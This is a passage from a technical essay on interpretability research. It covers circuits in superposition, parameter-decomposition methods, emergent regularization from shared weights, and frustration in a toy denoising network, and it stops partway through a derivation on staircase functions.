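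Depth is another difficulty, because small errors in one layer feed into the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that push each feature back towards 0 or 1. These layers let a network of width $N$ imitate a sparse logic circuit with about $N^{1.5}$ gates per layer, up to logarithmic factors, at any depth polynomial in the circuit's width.

They also proved that each AND can already be recovered from a wide enough layer with random weights by taking a weighted sum of its neurons. So being able to read a feature from a layer does not show that the network uses it. Finding a circuit requires an intervention, such as removing the supposed circuit and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

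### Packing whole circuits into a network

*Circuits in Superposition* (2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, extended the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small networks, but its calculation of how errors spread through several layers was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) gives a corrected construction.

Suppose that $T$ circuits, each with $m$ neurons per layer, have to share a network of width $N$, and that at most $z$ of them are active on any input. Each circuit neuron gets several copies among the large network's neurons, and neurons of different circuits may share at most one copy. The large network's weights between two layers are then a sum with one term per circuit:

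$$W=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_t\,w_t\,U_t .$$

Here $U_t$ averages the copies of each neuron in circuit $t$ to recover its value, $w_t$ contains the circuit's own weights, and $E_t$ writes the results to the copies in the next layer.

Interference arises in two steps. An active circuit's signal first leaks into inactive circuits that share some of its neurons. Because the inactive circuits' weights are still in the matrix, the next layer turns the leaked signal into noise, some of which reaches the active circuits. Without correction, the error would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Tm/N}$ per layer, or about 3 for 10,000 circuits of ten neurons each in a network of width 10,000.

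The construction contains this noise by requiring that a circuit's neurons stay at exactly zero when their input is only slightly disturbed. Noise can then pass only through the few neurons that active circuits are using. From the second layer on, the typical error relative to the signal is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{z\,T\,m^2}{N^2}},$$

and it accumulates slowly with depth. To keep the error small for every circuit on every input, $z^2\,T\log T\,m^2/N^2$ must also be small. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of circuits that fit is therefore

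$$T_{\max}\approx\frac{N^2}{z^2m^2}.$$

In the same example, the 10,000 circuits are ten times as many as would fit if each had its own neurons. Ignoring unknown constant factors, the formulas give a typical error of 0.14 and a worst-case error of 0.61 when two circuits are active at once. When ten are active, the typical error is 0.32, but the worst-case error is 3, three times the signal. The circuits' own weights amount to only 1 per cent of the network's.

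Doubling a network's width quadruples both the number of weights and the number of circuits that fit in it. A network can store exponentially many features in superposition, but it cannot compute with that many, because each circuit takes up some of the information the weights can hold.

### More circuits means fewer copies

The conjecture also requires each circuit to have effectively infinite width, but packing many circuits into one network limits their width. In the example, the copies of each circuit neuron are drawn from 1,000 network neurons, which form 499,500 pairs. A circuit neuron with $S$ copies uses $S(S-1)/2$ of these pairs, and no two circuits may use the same pair, so with 10,000 circuits each circuit neuron can have at most ten copies. If the network contained only one circuit, each could have 1,000. By the $1/\sqrt N$ rule, random deviations in an average over ten neurons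 are about 32 per cent of a single neuron's spread, compared with 3 per cent for 1,000.

In general, the number of copies is at most about $N/(m\sqrt T)$. When the network holds as many circuits as it can, this limit is roughly $z$, the number of circuits active at once, whatever the width. In a practical example from *Rotations in Superposition* (2025), which develops the construction further, the signal that marks a circuit as active had only six copies, each a pair of neurons, and adding more would have broken the rule on sharing.

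The number of copies of each circuit therefore depends on how close real networks are to capacity. If the number of circuits stays fixed as the network widens, each circuit gets more copies and approaches infinite width. If larger networks instead learn as many more circuits as they can hold, each circuit may never have many copies. The exact limit comes from a rule this construction uses to bound its worst errors, and a network whose circuits shared neurons more heavily could have more copies. But the tradeoff between the number of circuits and the number of copies of each is likely to be more general, since both use the same neurons.

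### What training finds

These constructions show what weights can express, but *Circuits in Superposition* warns that what networks learn depends on training, and that real data may lack the kind of sparsity that would encourage sparse circuits.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested this by training a small network on the pairwise AND task with fewer neurons than pairs. The network learned dense circuits, unlike the sparse random connections in the theoretical construction. This is evidence against that construction, but weaker evidence against the general idea. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the worst interference only appears from the second layer on, so a network with one hidden layer doesn't have to suppress it. Linda Linsefors, who worked on the corrected construction, reports that one-layer toy networks connected their circuits sparsely to neurons only when she imitated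 a deeper layer by adding noise to the inputs. She describes these results as preliminary and doubts that she used the right loss function.

### Splitting the weights

The packing formula suggests a way to look for circuits in a trained network. If the weights are a sum with one term per circuit, a researcher might recover the terms from the sum. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method for this called attribution-based parameter decomposition. A component is a complete list of values for all the network's weights, most of which may be zero. The method looks for components with three properties:

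- They add up to the original weights.
- Only a few are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Each is simple, which the method takes to mean that its matrices have low rank.

A rank-one matrix reads from a single direction in one layer and writes to a single direction in the next. The rank of any matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In the network that stores five features in two dimensions, the components they found were about 11 per cent too small but pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. In another network, 50 neurons had to compute 100 simple functions. The method found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of another function.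 The main weakness was practical, since each component takes as much memory as the whole network and the method worked only within a narrow range of settings. One of these settings was the number of components active at a time, which nobody would know in advance for a real network.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation the components require by building them from rank-one pieces of individual weight matrices, called subcomponents. A small auxiliary network estimates how important each subcomponent is for a given input. The method then shrinks the unimportant ones by random amounts, which should leave the output unchanged. It recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones, but had not yet been tested on a network whose mechanisms were unknown.

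In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) describe another method. It calculates how small changes in a network's weights would alter the difference between its output on one input and its output on another, randomly chosen one. The components, called subnetworks, are low-rank directions of change in the weights, and a few of them should account for the result on any input. In the five-feature toy network, the method found the five correct subnetworks with a reconstruction error of 19 per cent, which the researchers attribute to interference between features. They also applied it to a transformer and an image network, with preliminary results. Because the method uses only small changes, it shows which weights a behaviour is sensitive to but does not guarantee that subtracting a subnetwork would switch the behaviour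 off.

### A whole language model in pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere decomposed a complete but small language model, a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that translate between words and vectors, into rank-one subcomponents. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 of them, or 2 per cent, mattered at any one position in a text.

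The new method replaces some of the random shrinking with an adversary that searches for the most harmful combination. If the test only checked whether the important subcomponents could reproduce the output with all the others removed, researchers could pass it by inventing a separate component for every input, chosen to give the right output for that input alone. The result would be a lookup table unrelated to the network's mechanisms. It fails when an adversary can leave some of the supposedly unimportant components switched on, because they disturb the output.

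Many subcomponents had recognisable roles. One responded to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Bushnaq and colleagues traced attention to recent words to a pair of subcomponents that spanned several attention heads, though this behaviour is usually credited to a single head. Removing one of the pair weakened attention to recent words far more than removing any comparable subcomponent did.

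How much of its ability the model keeps depends on what happens to the unimportant subcomponents. In the table, a lower loss means better prediction. The last column shows how far through its original training the model had the same loss, as a percentage of the total training computation.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
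| Unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is numerically small but corresponds to a large drop in ability, because loss falls only slowly late in training. The decomposition may therefore leave out much of what distinguishes a well-trained model from a poor one.

Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents severely damages the model's output, and an adversary that searches for longer finds more damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how far the decomposed model's predictions differed from the original's. The divergence was 0.83 after the adversary had searched for 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps.

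This may be partly a side effect of superposition. Suppose that 10,000 inactive circuits each push an output up or down by 0.01, at random. Together they typically push it by about 1. An adversary that removes all the downward pushes leaves a total upward push of about 50. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar point and argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. But they have no rule for how much robustness is enough, so the adversarial test cannot yet distinguish a wrong decomposition from a correct one with ordinary interference.

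The circuits for individual predictions were also larger than they first appeared. To predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >", 14 subcomponents were enough when all the others were removed, but these 14 failed completely against an adversary. For the same bracket predicted just after "u", a set chosen to withstand an adversary had 162 subcomponents. A person could hardly understand 162 interacting parts at a glance, even though both sets are a small fraction of the 10,000 subcomponents, and closing a bracket is among the easier things a language model does.

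The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for models people care about. The paper is more cautious and notes that 67 million parameters is still small and that larger models may reveal new problems.

### One task at a time

If a network consists of circuits, researchers should be able to extract the circuits for one task without decomposing the rest of the network. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) do this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They divide only the weights that matter for chosen inputs into subcomponents and leave everything else as a single remainder.

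In their broadest test, they extracted the parts of the same four-layer model that it uses to predict CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The extraction produced 1,638 subcomponents and used about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition. Running alone, these subcomponents predicted CSS fairly similarly to the full model, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was 2 or more on every other language they tried. Some subcomponents were very specific. For example, one responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

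Before this, they had checked the method on only two phrases common in Python code, "import numpy as", which continues with "np", and "import pandas as", which continues with "pd". Decomposing the model for both phrases together gave 77 subcomponents. Of these, 69 also appeared when they decomposed it for each phrase separately: 18 for numpy only, 19 for pandas only and 32 for both. If the subcomponents were arbitrary products of the method, there would be little reason to expect this much overlap between the joint and separate decompositions.

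In a larger model with 12 layers, Vigouroux and Sharkey exchanged the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents. The model then continued "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most of its other predictions barely changed. The method had not trained the subcomponents for such an exchange, so this is some of the best evidence that they correspond to working parts. But the task is close to a best case, since a model can memorise two short phrases without much connection to anything else it does. The earlier team's editing experiment was less impressive. They made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face by changing one subcomponent by hand, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects.

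### Networks trained to come apart

Another approach is to train a network so that its circuits are easy to find. Training can force almost all of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. A circuit in such a weight-sparse network is a small set of neurons or attention channels, with their connections, that still performs a chosen task after researchers remove the rest of the network. For simple tasks, these circuits can be small enough for a person to follow completely.

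Restricting a transformer to sparse weights changes what it learns. Weight-sparse transformers show that small circuits can be enough for a task, but an ordinary transformer, which can use all its weights, may perform the same task in a more tangled way. Attempts to explain existing dense networks using weight-sparse ones are still preliminary.

### Indirect support

Studies of arithmetic in language models also suggest that the networks contain many small parts. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that several models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general procedure. Individual neurons apply simple rules, each of which makes a set of answers more likely. For $226-68$, one rule might promote answers between 150 and 180, another answers that end in 8, and a few more would narrow the choice to 158. Together, such rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy.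 This fits the idea that an ability is a collection of simple mechanisms, but since the rules belonged to individual neurons, it fits less well with the idea that each mechanism has many interchangeable neurons.

The quantization model of scaling, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from the way language models improve with size. Their loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of parameters. The model explains this by supposing that networks learn separate skills, or quanta, in order of usefulness. If the $k$-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss that remains after learning the first $n$ skills is roughly proportional to

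$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

A smooth loss curve can therefore be the sum of many sudden, separate gains. If larger networks have room for more skills, their loss falls as a power of their size. But other theories predict power laws without assuming separate skills, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for circuits. The model also implies that larger networks keep adding skills, which leaves less room for extra copies of each.

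### Different runs find different parts

If a network has a definite set of circuits, two runs of the same method should find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model several times from different random starting points, then compared each subcomponent in one run with the most similar one in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for the directions they write, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28, compared with 0.01. The runs agreed far more than chance would explain, but they did not find the same subcomponents.

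Some of this disagreement could arise even when runs find the same circuit. In modular addition, each frequency needs both a cosine and a sine, which together span a plane. One run might divide the plane into cosine and sine, and another into two directions halfway between them. Their best matches would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. If this were the main cause, grouping subcomponents that work together into larger components should improve agreement. In the language model, grouping raised it only from 0.28 to 0.32. This gives no sign that the runs agree on larger circuits, but the grouping method was not carefully tuned, and a better one might show more agreement.

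Targeted decomposition gave more consistent results. When Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated their search for the numpy and pandas mechanisms from a different random start, the two sets of subcomponents agreed strongly, especially in the directions they read. So a narrow task may have a fairly definite set of parts even if the whole model does not. Or the runs may have agreed because, with only two phrases, the method had fewer possible decompositions to find.

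Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method, parameter decomposition, with transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate a layer using a large dictionary of units, few of which are active at once. Standard transcoders agreed better between runs, with a similarity of 0.81, but they divided features more finely with a larger dictionary. About 57 per cent of the units in a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one counterpart in a dictionary of about 32,000. Parameter decomposition used roughly the same number of subcomponents even when eight times as many were available.

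A model can also be divided into its individual neurons or into learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that learns its own set of features from a layer's activity. Starting from neurons may therefore give equally sparse descriptions without the extensive additional training needed to find those features.

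Bushnaq and colleagues suspect there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions. The conjecture could still hold if the alternatives were different descriptions of the same circuits, as with the rotated cosine and sine. It would be harder to defend if two decompositions assigned the same behaviour to different circuits of unequal complexity, because whether each circuit counted as simple would then depend on which decomposition a researcher found.

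### Complexity and redundancy remain unmeasured

The conjecture requires circuits that are simple by a measure that does not depend on width, and redundant enough for averages over neurons to be reliable. None of these methods measures both properties, and the proxy they use for complexity can be badly wrong.

Cloning a network multiplies its neurons but leaves the rank of the matrices between its hidden layers unchanged, because the copied rows and columns add no new directions. A measure of complexity should have this property, but rank also ignores what the neurons compute from their inputs. The network that computes the parity of 100 bits with 100 neurons is an extreme case. All its neurons receive the same sum of the bits and differ only in their thresholds, so its input matrix has rank one. A layer that merely copies 100 bits has rank 100, which would make copying a hundred times as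 complex as parity.

Low rank doesn't guarantee a single mechanism either. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the direction they read and another when it pointed the opposite way. They penalized subcomponents that were active too often, to encourage the two computations to split into separate subcomponents. They acknowledge that they still lack a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Reduced entropy is such a measure in theory, but estimating it for one circuit in a language model would first require isolating the function the circuit computes.

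Redundancy is just as hard to see in these results. A subcomponent that feeds a hidden layer consists of a direction it reads and a list of how strongly it writes to each neuron. If 100 neurons do the same job, one subcomponent can write to all of them, and counting subcomponents then doesn't distinguish a circuit with 100 interchangeable neurons from one that relies on a single neuron.

When a network has several separate mechanisms for the same task, the methods may discard some of them, because they favor explanations with few active parts and one mechanism may be enough to reproduce the output. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that this could happen in full decompositions and might be worse in their own, where the undivided remainder can absorb the spare mechanisms. A circuit could then look smaller and less redundant than it is.

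## How circuits affect one another through shared resources

Two circuits in the same network can affect each other even if neither uses the other's output, because they share limited resources. Vaintrob names weight norm, which is the sum of the squared weights, and entropy, which is the freedom of the weights to vary. Each circuit reduces entropy by fixing some of the weights. A third resource is the room in a layer. Vaintrob leaves the list open and insists only that a theory always track weight norm.

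Sharing weight norm puts each circuit under extra pressure to keep its weights small. Vaintrob calls this effect emergent regularization and expects it to be strong enough to change which infinite-width limit applies. In a network with lazy scaling and many circuits, each circuit would behave as if it were alone in a network with mean-field scaling. Mean-field theory could then describe circuits in networks without mean-field scaling.

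### The price of weight norm

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what this claim depends on. Suppose that a circuit with weight norm $b$ has a loss of $a/b$, so that doubling its norm halves its loss. Suppose also that $K$ such circuits must share a fixed total norm $B$. Each gets $B/K$, and the benefit of a little more norm, which acts as its price, is

$$-\frac{d}{db}\Big(\frac ab\Big)\Big|_{b=B/K}=\frac{aK^2}{B^2}.$$

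With $a=0.01$ and $B=10$, a single circuit has a loss of 0.001, and the marginal value of the shared resource is 0.0001. With 100 circuits, each has a loss of 0.1, and the marginal value is 1, 10,000 times higher. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the mean-field penalty on readout weights is also 10,000 times the lazy one, so in this model 100 circuits would be enough to offset that difference.

But engineers usually fix the penalty, $\lambda$ per unit of norm, and let the total norm grow. If the circuits use separate weights, each then minimises $a/b+\lambda b$ on its own, which gives $b=\sqrt{a/\lambda}$ however many other circuits there are. With $\lambda=0.0001$, one circuit has a norm of 10 and a hundred circuits have a total norm of 1,000.

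The exception is when adding tasks makes each task rarer. If a task comes up in a fraction $p$ of the training examples, its circuit minimises

$$p\,\frac ab+\lambda b=p\Big(\frac ab+\frac{\lambda}{p}\,b\Big),$$

so the effective penalty is $\lambda/p$. A task that comes up once in 100 examples has a penalty 100 times as strong, and its circuit's norm falls from 10 to 1. A language model has a great many rare tasks, so this effect could be large. It comes from the rarity of the task, though, and a circuit for a rare task would have the same small norm if the other examples required no circuits at all.

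Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, trained small networks with a fixed penalty. In a network with 1,000 hidden neurons that learned to square a number, the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the number of neurons in use, matching the $a/b$ form with neurons in place of norm. They then trained a network to square two numbers separately, with three quarters of the loss coming from the first. The first task used about 2.35 times as many neurons as the second, and this ratio stayed the same when they changed the overall importance of accuracy. The fixed-penalty model also predicts a constant ratio, but a smaller one of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. Because the network had unused neurons and each neuron in use served only one task, a fixed penalty applied to each task separately would explain the constant ratio as well as the competition for neurons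 that Song and colleagues describe.

A larger penalty also doesn't guarantee mean-field behaviour. In the mean-field scaling, accuracy also counts for more as the network widens. Without that increase, the penalty may prevent the network from learning the circuit. Suppose leaving out a circuit adds 1 to the loss. With $a=0.01$ and a fixed total norm of 10, the network does best with 500 circuits and should leave any further tasks unlearned.

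### Running out of room

A layer's room really is fixed, unlike its total norm. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of it each feature occupies. If the vector $W_i$ lists how strongly feature $i$ acts on each neuron, the feature's capacity is

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. Five features at the corners of a pentagon have a capacity of 0.4 each, which adds up to the two dimensions available. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, $D$. When a network minimises its loss, giving slightly more capacity to any feature that has part of a dimension would reduce the loss by the same amount. The most important features may get a whole dimension each and the least important none.

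Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs with fewer neurons than inputs. Interference from feature $i$ adds $2n_i^2/C_i$ to the loss, where $n_i$ is the squared length of $W_i$. This again has the form $a/b$. If the lengths stayed fixed, the reduction in loss per unit of added capacity would grow with the square of the number of features.

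In their solution the lengths shrink as well. Suppose that all features are equally important, each is active 10 per cent of the time, and active features have the same strength but a random sign. As the layer fills up, the formulas give:

| Features per neuron | Squared length of each feature | Price of capacity, relative to one feature per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 2.7 |
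| 10 | 0.33 | 11 |

The interference penalty never rises above about 20, because smaller weights cause less interference. The training objective itself does not penalize weights, so crowding alone makes them shrink, an example of emergent regularization in a solved model.

The interference terms in the loss show where the extra pressure comes from. For features that point in random directions, the terms involving feature $i$ add up to about

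$$\frac{4}{D}\,n_i\sum_{j\ne i}n_j .$$

This acts as a penalty on the squared weights of feature $i$, and its strength depends on the other features only through their combined size. Vaintrob described his own model of superposition in a similar way when he told a reader that the features are independent theories that interact through a mass term, which is a physicist's name for this kind of quadratic penalty. So the case for emergent regularization is stronger for circuits that share neurons than for circuits that share only a weight penalty.

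Crowding can also eliminate features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation, in which a network represents all its features, from partial representation, in which it drops some even though the rest overlap. Adding a circuit to a crowded network could therefore remove an old one entirely, rather than just shrink its weights.

### Many tasks on one hidden layer

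Emergent regularization is supposed to get the hidden neurons of a lazy network moving. Related calculations show that many tasks can do this, though by a different route. With a single output, the data multiply the prior probability of a neuron's input weights $w$ by a factor whose exponent shrinks like $1/N$, so the neuron freezes. If $K$ outputs share the hidden layer, each contributes a factor of its own, and together they give

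$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\sum_\mu t_{k\mu}\,\varphi(w\cdot x_\mu)\Big]^2\Big),$$

where $t_{k\mu}$ is the pull from output $k$ on training input $x_\mu$. For a fixed number of outputs, the exponent still vanishes as the network widens. If the number of outputs grows in proportion to $N$, it need not.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods*, studied deep Gaussian processes, close relatives of Bayesian neural networks in which each layer is a random function. They proved that the labels don't affect the hidden layers in the usual infinite-width limit, but do when the number of outputs grows along with the width. A model with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 50 examples, closely matched the predictions of the new limit. *Why bigger is not always better* (2019) describes how the prior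 increasingly determines what the hidden layers of a Bayesian network represent as the network becomes wider relative to its number of outputs. *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (2021) proves that learning one task cannot help with another in the lazy limit, where the kernel is fixed and treats the outputs as independent.

These results support the idea that the number of tasks can decide which limit applies, but through tasks reinforcing one another rather than competing. For ordinary data, Yang and colleagues in effect make $N$ copies of the same labels, so all the outputs pull the hidden layer in the same direction. If 10,000 unrelated tasks each needed a different feature, the pull towards any one feature would still be about as weak as for a single task. The calculation therefore applies to circuits that share a representation, such as many circuits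 that all depend on detecting whether a text is in French, but not to circuits that only share space.

Sharing neurons can even reduce the weight norm that circuits need. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer that fit several tasks with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. After the best rescaling of its weights, a neuron adds an amount to this sum proportional to $\sqrt{v_1^2+\dots+v_T^2}$, where $v_t$ is its output weight for task $t$ before the rescaling. Adding an output weight of 1 for a new task raises this square root from 0 to 1 if no other task uses the neuron, but only from 10 to about 10.05 if the neuron's other output weights already have a combined length of 10.

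Sharing a neuron also changes how the weight penalty grows. If the other tasks' weights on a neuron have combined length $c$, adding a small weight $v$ increases the penalty by about $v^2/2c$. Splitting $v$ equally between two such neurons halves the increase, whereas splitting it between two neurons that only this task uses doesn't reduce it. Sharing therefore favors spreading each task over the available neurons, which provides the redundancy the conjecture requires. Nakhleh and colleagues prove that, with many interchangeable tasks, the solution for each one comes close to a kernel method. Training still determines which neurons define the kernel, as in the mean-field limit, so the network isn't lazy.

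In one experiment, several networks learned to fit the same eight points in a plane. When trained on that task alone, they learned visibly different functions. When each also had to fit 100 tasks with random labels, they all learned nearly the same, smoother function. Even unrelated tasks can therefore strongly affect a circuit, and here they made its behaviour more predictable.

### Removing noise from sparse signals

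Vaintrob's most detailed example of circuits in a crowded layer is his informal January 2026 study of noise removal, for which he and Lucas Teixeira ran experiments. The network's input is a long list of numbers. Two or three of them are 1, the rest are 0, and a little random noise is added to each. The network has to output the list without the noise. The researchers made the hidden layer narrower than the input, so that the numbers, or features, had to share neurons.

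The network has one hidden layer, with the activation function $\tanh(x)^3$ and no biases. Cubing suppresses small inputs much more than large ones: an input of 0.1 gives about 0.001, while an input of 1.5 gives about 0.74. With only two of the 3,072 features active, a network that always outputs zeros has a mean squared error of just 0.00065, so the researchers changed the loss to discourage that solution. They also trained on effectively unlimited data, so any irregularity in the final weights could not come from a chance selection of examples.

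In the main run, the network had 3,072 features and 1,024 hidden neurons. Each pair of a feature and a neuron has two weights, one into the neuron and one out of it, so Vaintrob plotted each pair as a point in the plane. The roughly three million points formed three clusters. Most pairs fell in a cluster where the input weight was near zero, so the neuron hardly responds to the feature. In the other two clusters, the input weight was near 1.5 or $-1.5$.

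For comparison, he trained a network with the same total number of weights but more neurons than features. Its weights took only five distinct values, apart from small numerical errors. In the crowded network, the points were scattered seemingly at random around the centre of each cluster. Both tasks treat all features alike, and neither network was short of data, so the scatter must come from the way the features share neurons.

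### Frustration and frozen noise

Vaintrob explains the scatter with frustration, an idea from the physics of magnets. For example, three tiny magnets, or spins, can each point up or down, and each pair has lower energy when its two spins point in opposite directions. Once two spins are opposite, the third must match one of them, so six of the eight possible arrangements tie for the lowest energy, each with one pair pointing the same way. Four spins in a square, where only neighbours interact, can alternate without conflict, and only two arrangements have the lowest energy. In a large triangular grid, the number of lowest-energy arrangements grows exponentially with size, and most of them look random. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) defines frustration more generally as the inability to choose spins that reach the minimum energy of a system without such conflicts.

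In the denoising network, the conflict comes from overlap, because 3,072 directions can't all be perpendicular in 1,024 dimensions. Their typical (root-mean-square) overlap can't be below 0.026, where 1 means that two directions are identical. Random directions already have an overlap of only 0.031, so an elaborate arrangement would gain little over a random one. This helps to explain why training produces a nearly random arrangement.

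In Vaintrob's simplified theory, each neuron responds to each feature with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and all the features it responds to have the same sign. Almost any such random pattern is close to optimal. He reports that the loss and other statistics of the trained network fit this description well.

The pattern then alters the exact sizes of the weights. If each neuron responds to a given feature with a probability of 10 per cent, for example, two features share about 10 of the 1,024 neurons on average, but one pair might share 5 and another 16. The best value for each weight depends on these accidental overlaps, so weights that would otherwise be equal end up slightly different. Physicists call this kind of randomness quenched, or frozen, because it stays the same while the network runs. In the roomy network, each neuron serves at most one feature, so there are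 no accidental overlaps to make the weights differ.

The theory predicts that the scatter in each cluster becomes Gaussian (a bell curve) in a suitable limit of large networks. The central cluster looked roughly Gaussian, though not uniform. The two outer clusters didn't look Gaussian and seemed to have additional structure, perhaps because each contained two types of point. Vaintrob suspects that the theory misses some subtle order and that the network, with only three times as many features as neurons, was barely large enough for it to apply. In another run, with 768 features, 512 neurons and a more conventional activation function and loss, he saw regular patterns that he couldn't model. The experiment therefore supports the theory's explanation of the irregularity's source better than it supports the exact distribution the theory predicts.

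Vaintrob and his collaborators hoped to publish a formal version of the theory in 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. In a talk on 3 September, *Statistical theory of learning sparse structure*, Vaintrob (2026) discussed mean-field work on toy models trained on sparse data. He also presented activations from real language models that have structure analogous to what the toy models learn. Such analogues would make the toy model more relevant, although similar activations could also arise without frustration.

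### Frozen noise as an interaction

Vaintrob regards the noise as partly good news for interpretability. Physical systems with irreducible noise often have largely independent structures at different scales, so a theorist can study one scale and treat the others as a random disturbance. In the denoising network, a theory of one feature could represent the other 3,071 by just the strength of the noise they cause. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) reports earlier work on another toy model that also fits this treatment, in which the terms by which one feature disturbs another were small and averaged to zero.

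But this independence is statistical, and it applies to a typical feature in a typical network. In one particular network, the noise is fixed by which features share which neurons. If two features share 16 neurons instead of 10, they disturb each other in the same way every time they are active together, and averaging over more inputs does not remove the disturbance. Editing one feature changes the background to which the other features' weights have adapted. The conjecture therefore has to include this fixed, or "frozen", noise as an interaction. It is an effect of shared resources only in a weak sense, because the theory predicts how large the disturbances are but not which circuits they affect.

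How much this matters depends on how large the disturbances are in real networks. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measured them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The paper rewrote the network as about 331 million direct connections between interpretable parts, such as words, learned features and predictions. Because these connections all pass through a space of only 256 dimensions, many could be side effects of superposition. For example, one strong connection raised the probability of "utions" after "IN", a combination that never occurs in the training text.

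Removing the least effective 70 per cent of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, and their effects were about ten times as large as those of any harmful one. This supports treating most interference as weak background noise. But the interference favouring "utions" did little damage partly because other paths through the network lowered that token's probability. Removing one of those paths could make the interference matter, so the effect of a connection that looks harmless in the intact network may still depend on other paths.

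*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related in the data. In its example, features for the moves of a hand game overlap with one another, and so do features for the sides of a coin, but the two groups don't overlap. Replacing the other features with random noise would erase this pattern. A theory would have to describe related features together, and the conjecture would then have to treat each group as a single circuit or explain the overlap through hierarchy.

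## How circuits build on one another across layers and scales

In Vaintrob's conjecture, circuits may form hierarchies as well as compete for resources. In the simplest case, one circuit's output is another's input, as when an image classifier's car detector uses its wheel detector. In another case, a fine rule corrects a coarse one. A language model might learn early in training that "York" often follows "New", and only later learn to use the rest of the text to predict "Orleans" in an article about Louisiana. The coarse rule still covers most cases, so the fine rule only handles the exceptions.

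In a trained network, circuits that build on one another need not be hard to study separately, because a researcher can take the output of an earlier circuit, such as a wheel detector, as given. Their training may be harder to study separately, because a network may be unable to learn one circuit until it has learned another.

### Staircases

Gradient descent can learn a ladder polynomial one term at a time, with each term preparing the next. To see how much the easier terms help, compare the last term alone with the whole polynomial, again with bits written as $1$ or $-1$:

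$$y=x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Both targets depend on three unknown bits out of $d$, and any method with fixed features, including the lazy limit, needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn either. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved in *The merged-staircase property* that gradient descent on a two-layer mean-field network learns the second target, which they call a staircase function, from a number of examples proportional to $d$, but can't learn the first from so few. Doubling $d$ therefore doubles the data the mean-field network needs for the staircase function, while the data a lazy network needs grows eightfold.

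The reason becomes visible in a single neuron whose input weights start near zero. Early in training the network's output is also near zero, so the error is roughly $y$ itself, and the weight on bit $i$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,x_i\,\varphi'(w\cdot x)\big].$$

For small weights, $\varphi'(w\cdot x)$ is a constant plus a multiple of $w\cdot x$, plus a multiple of $(w\cdot x)^2$, and so on. A product of random bits averages to zero unless every bit in it occurs an even number of times. For the staircase, the leading terms that survive are

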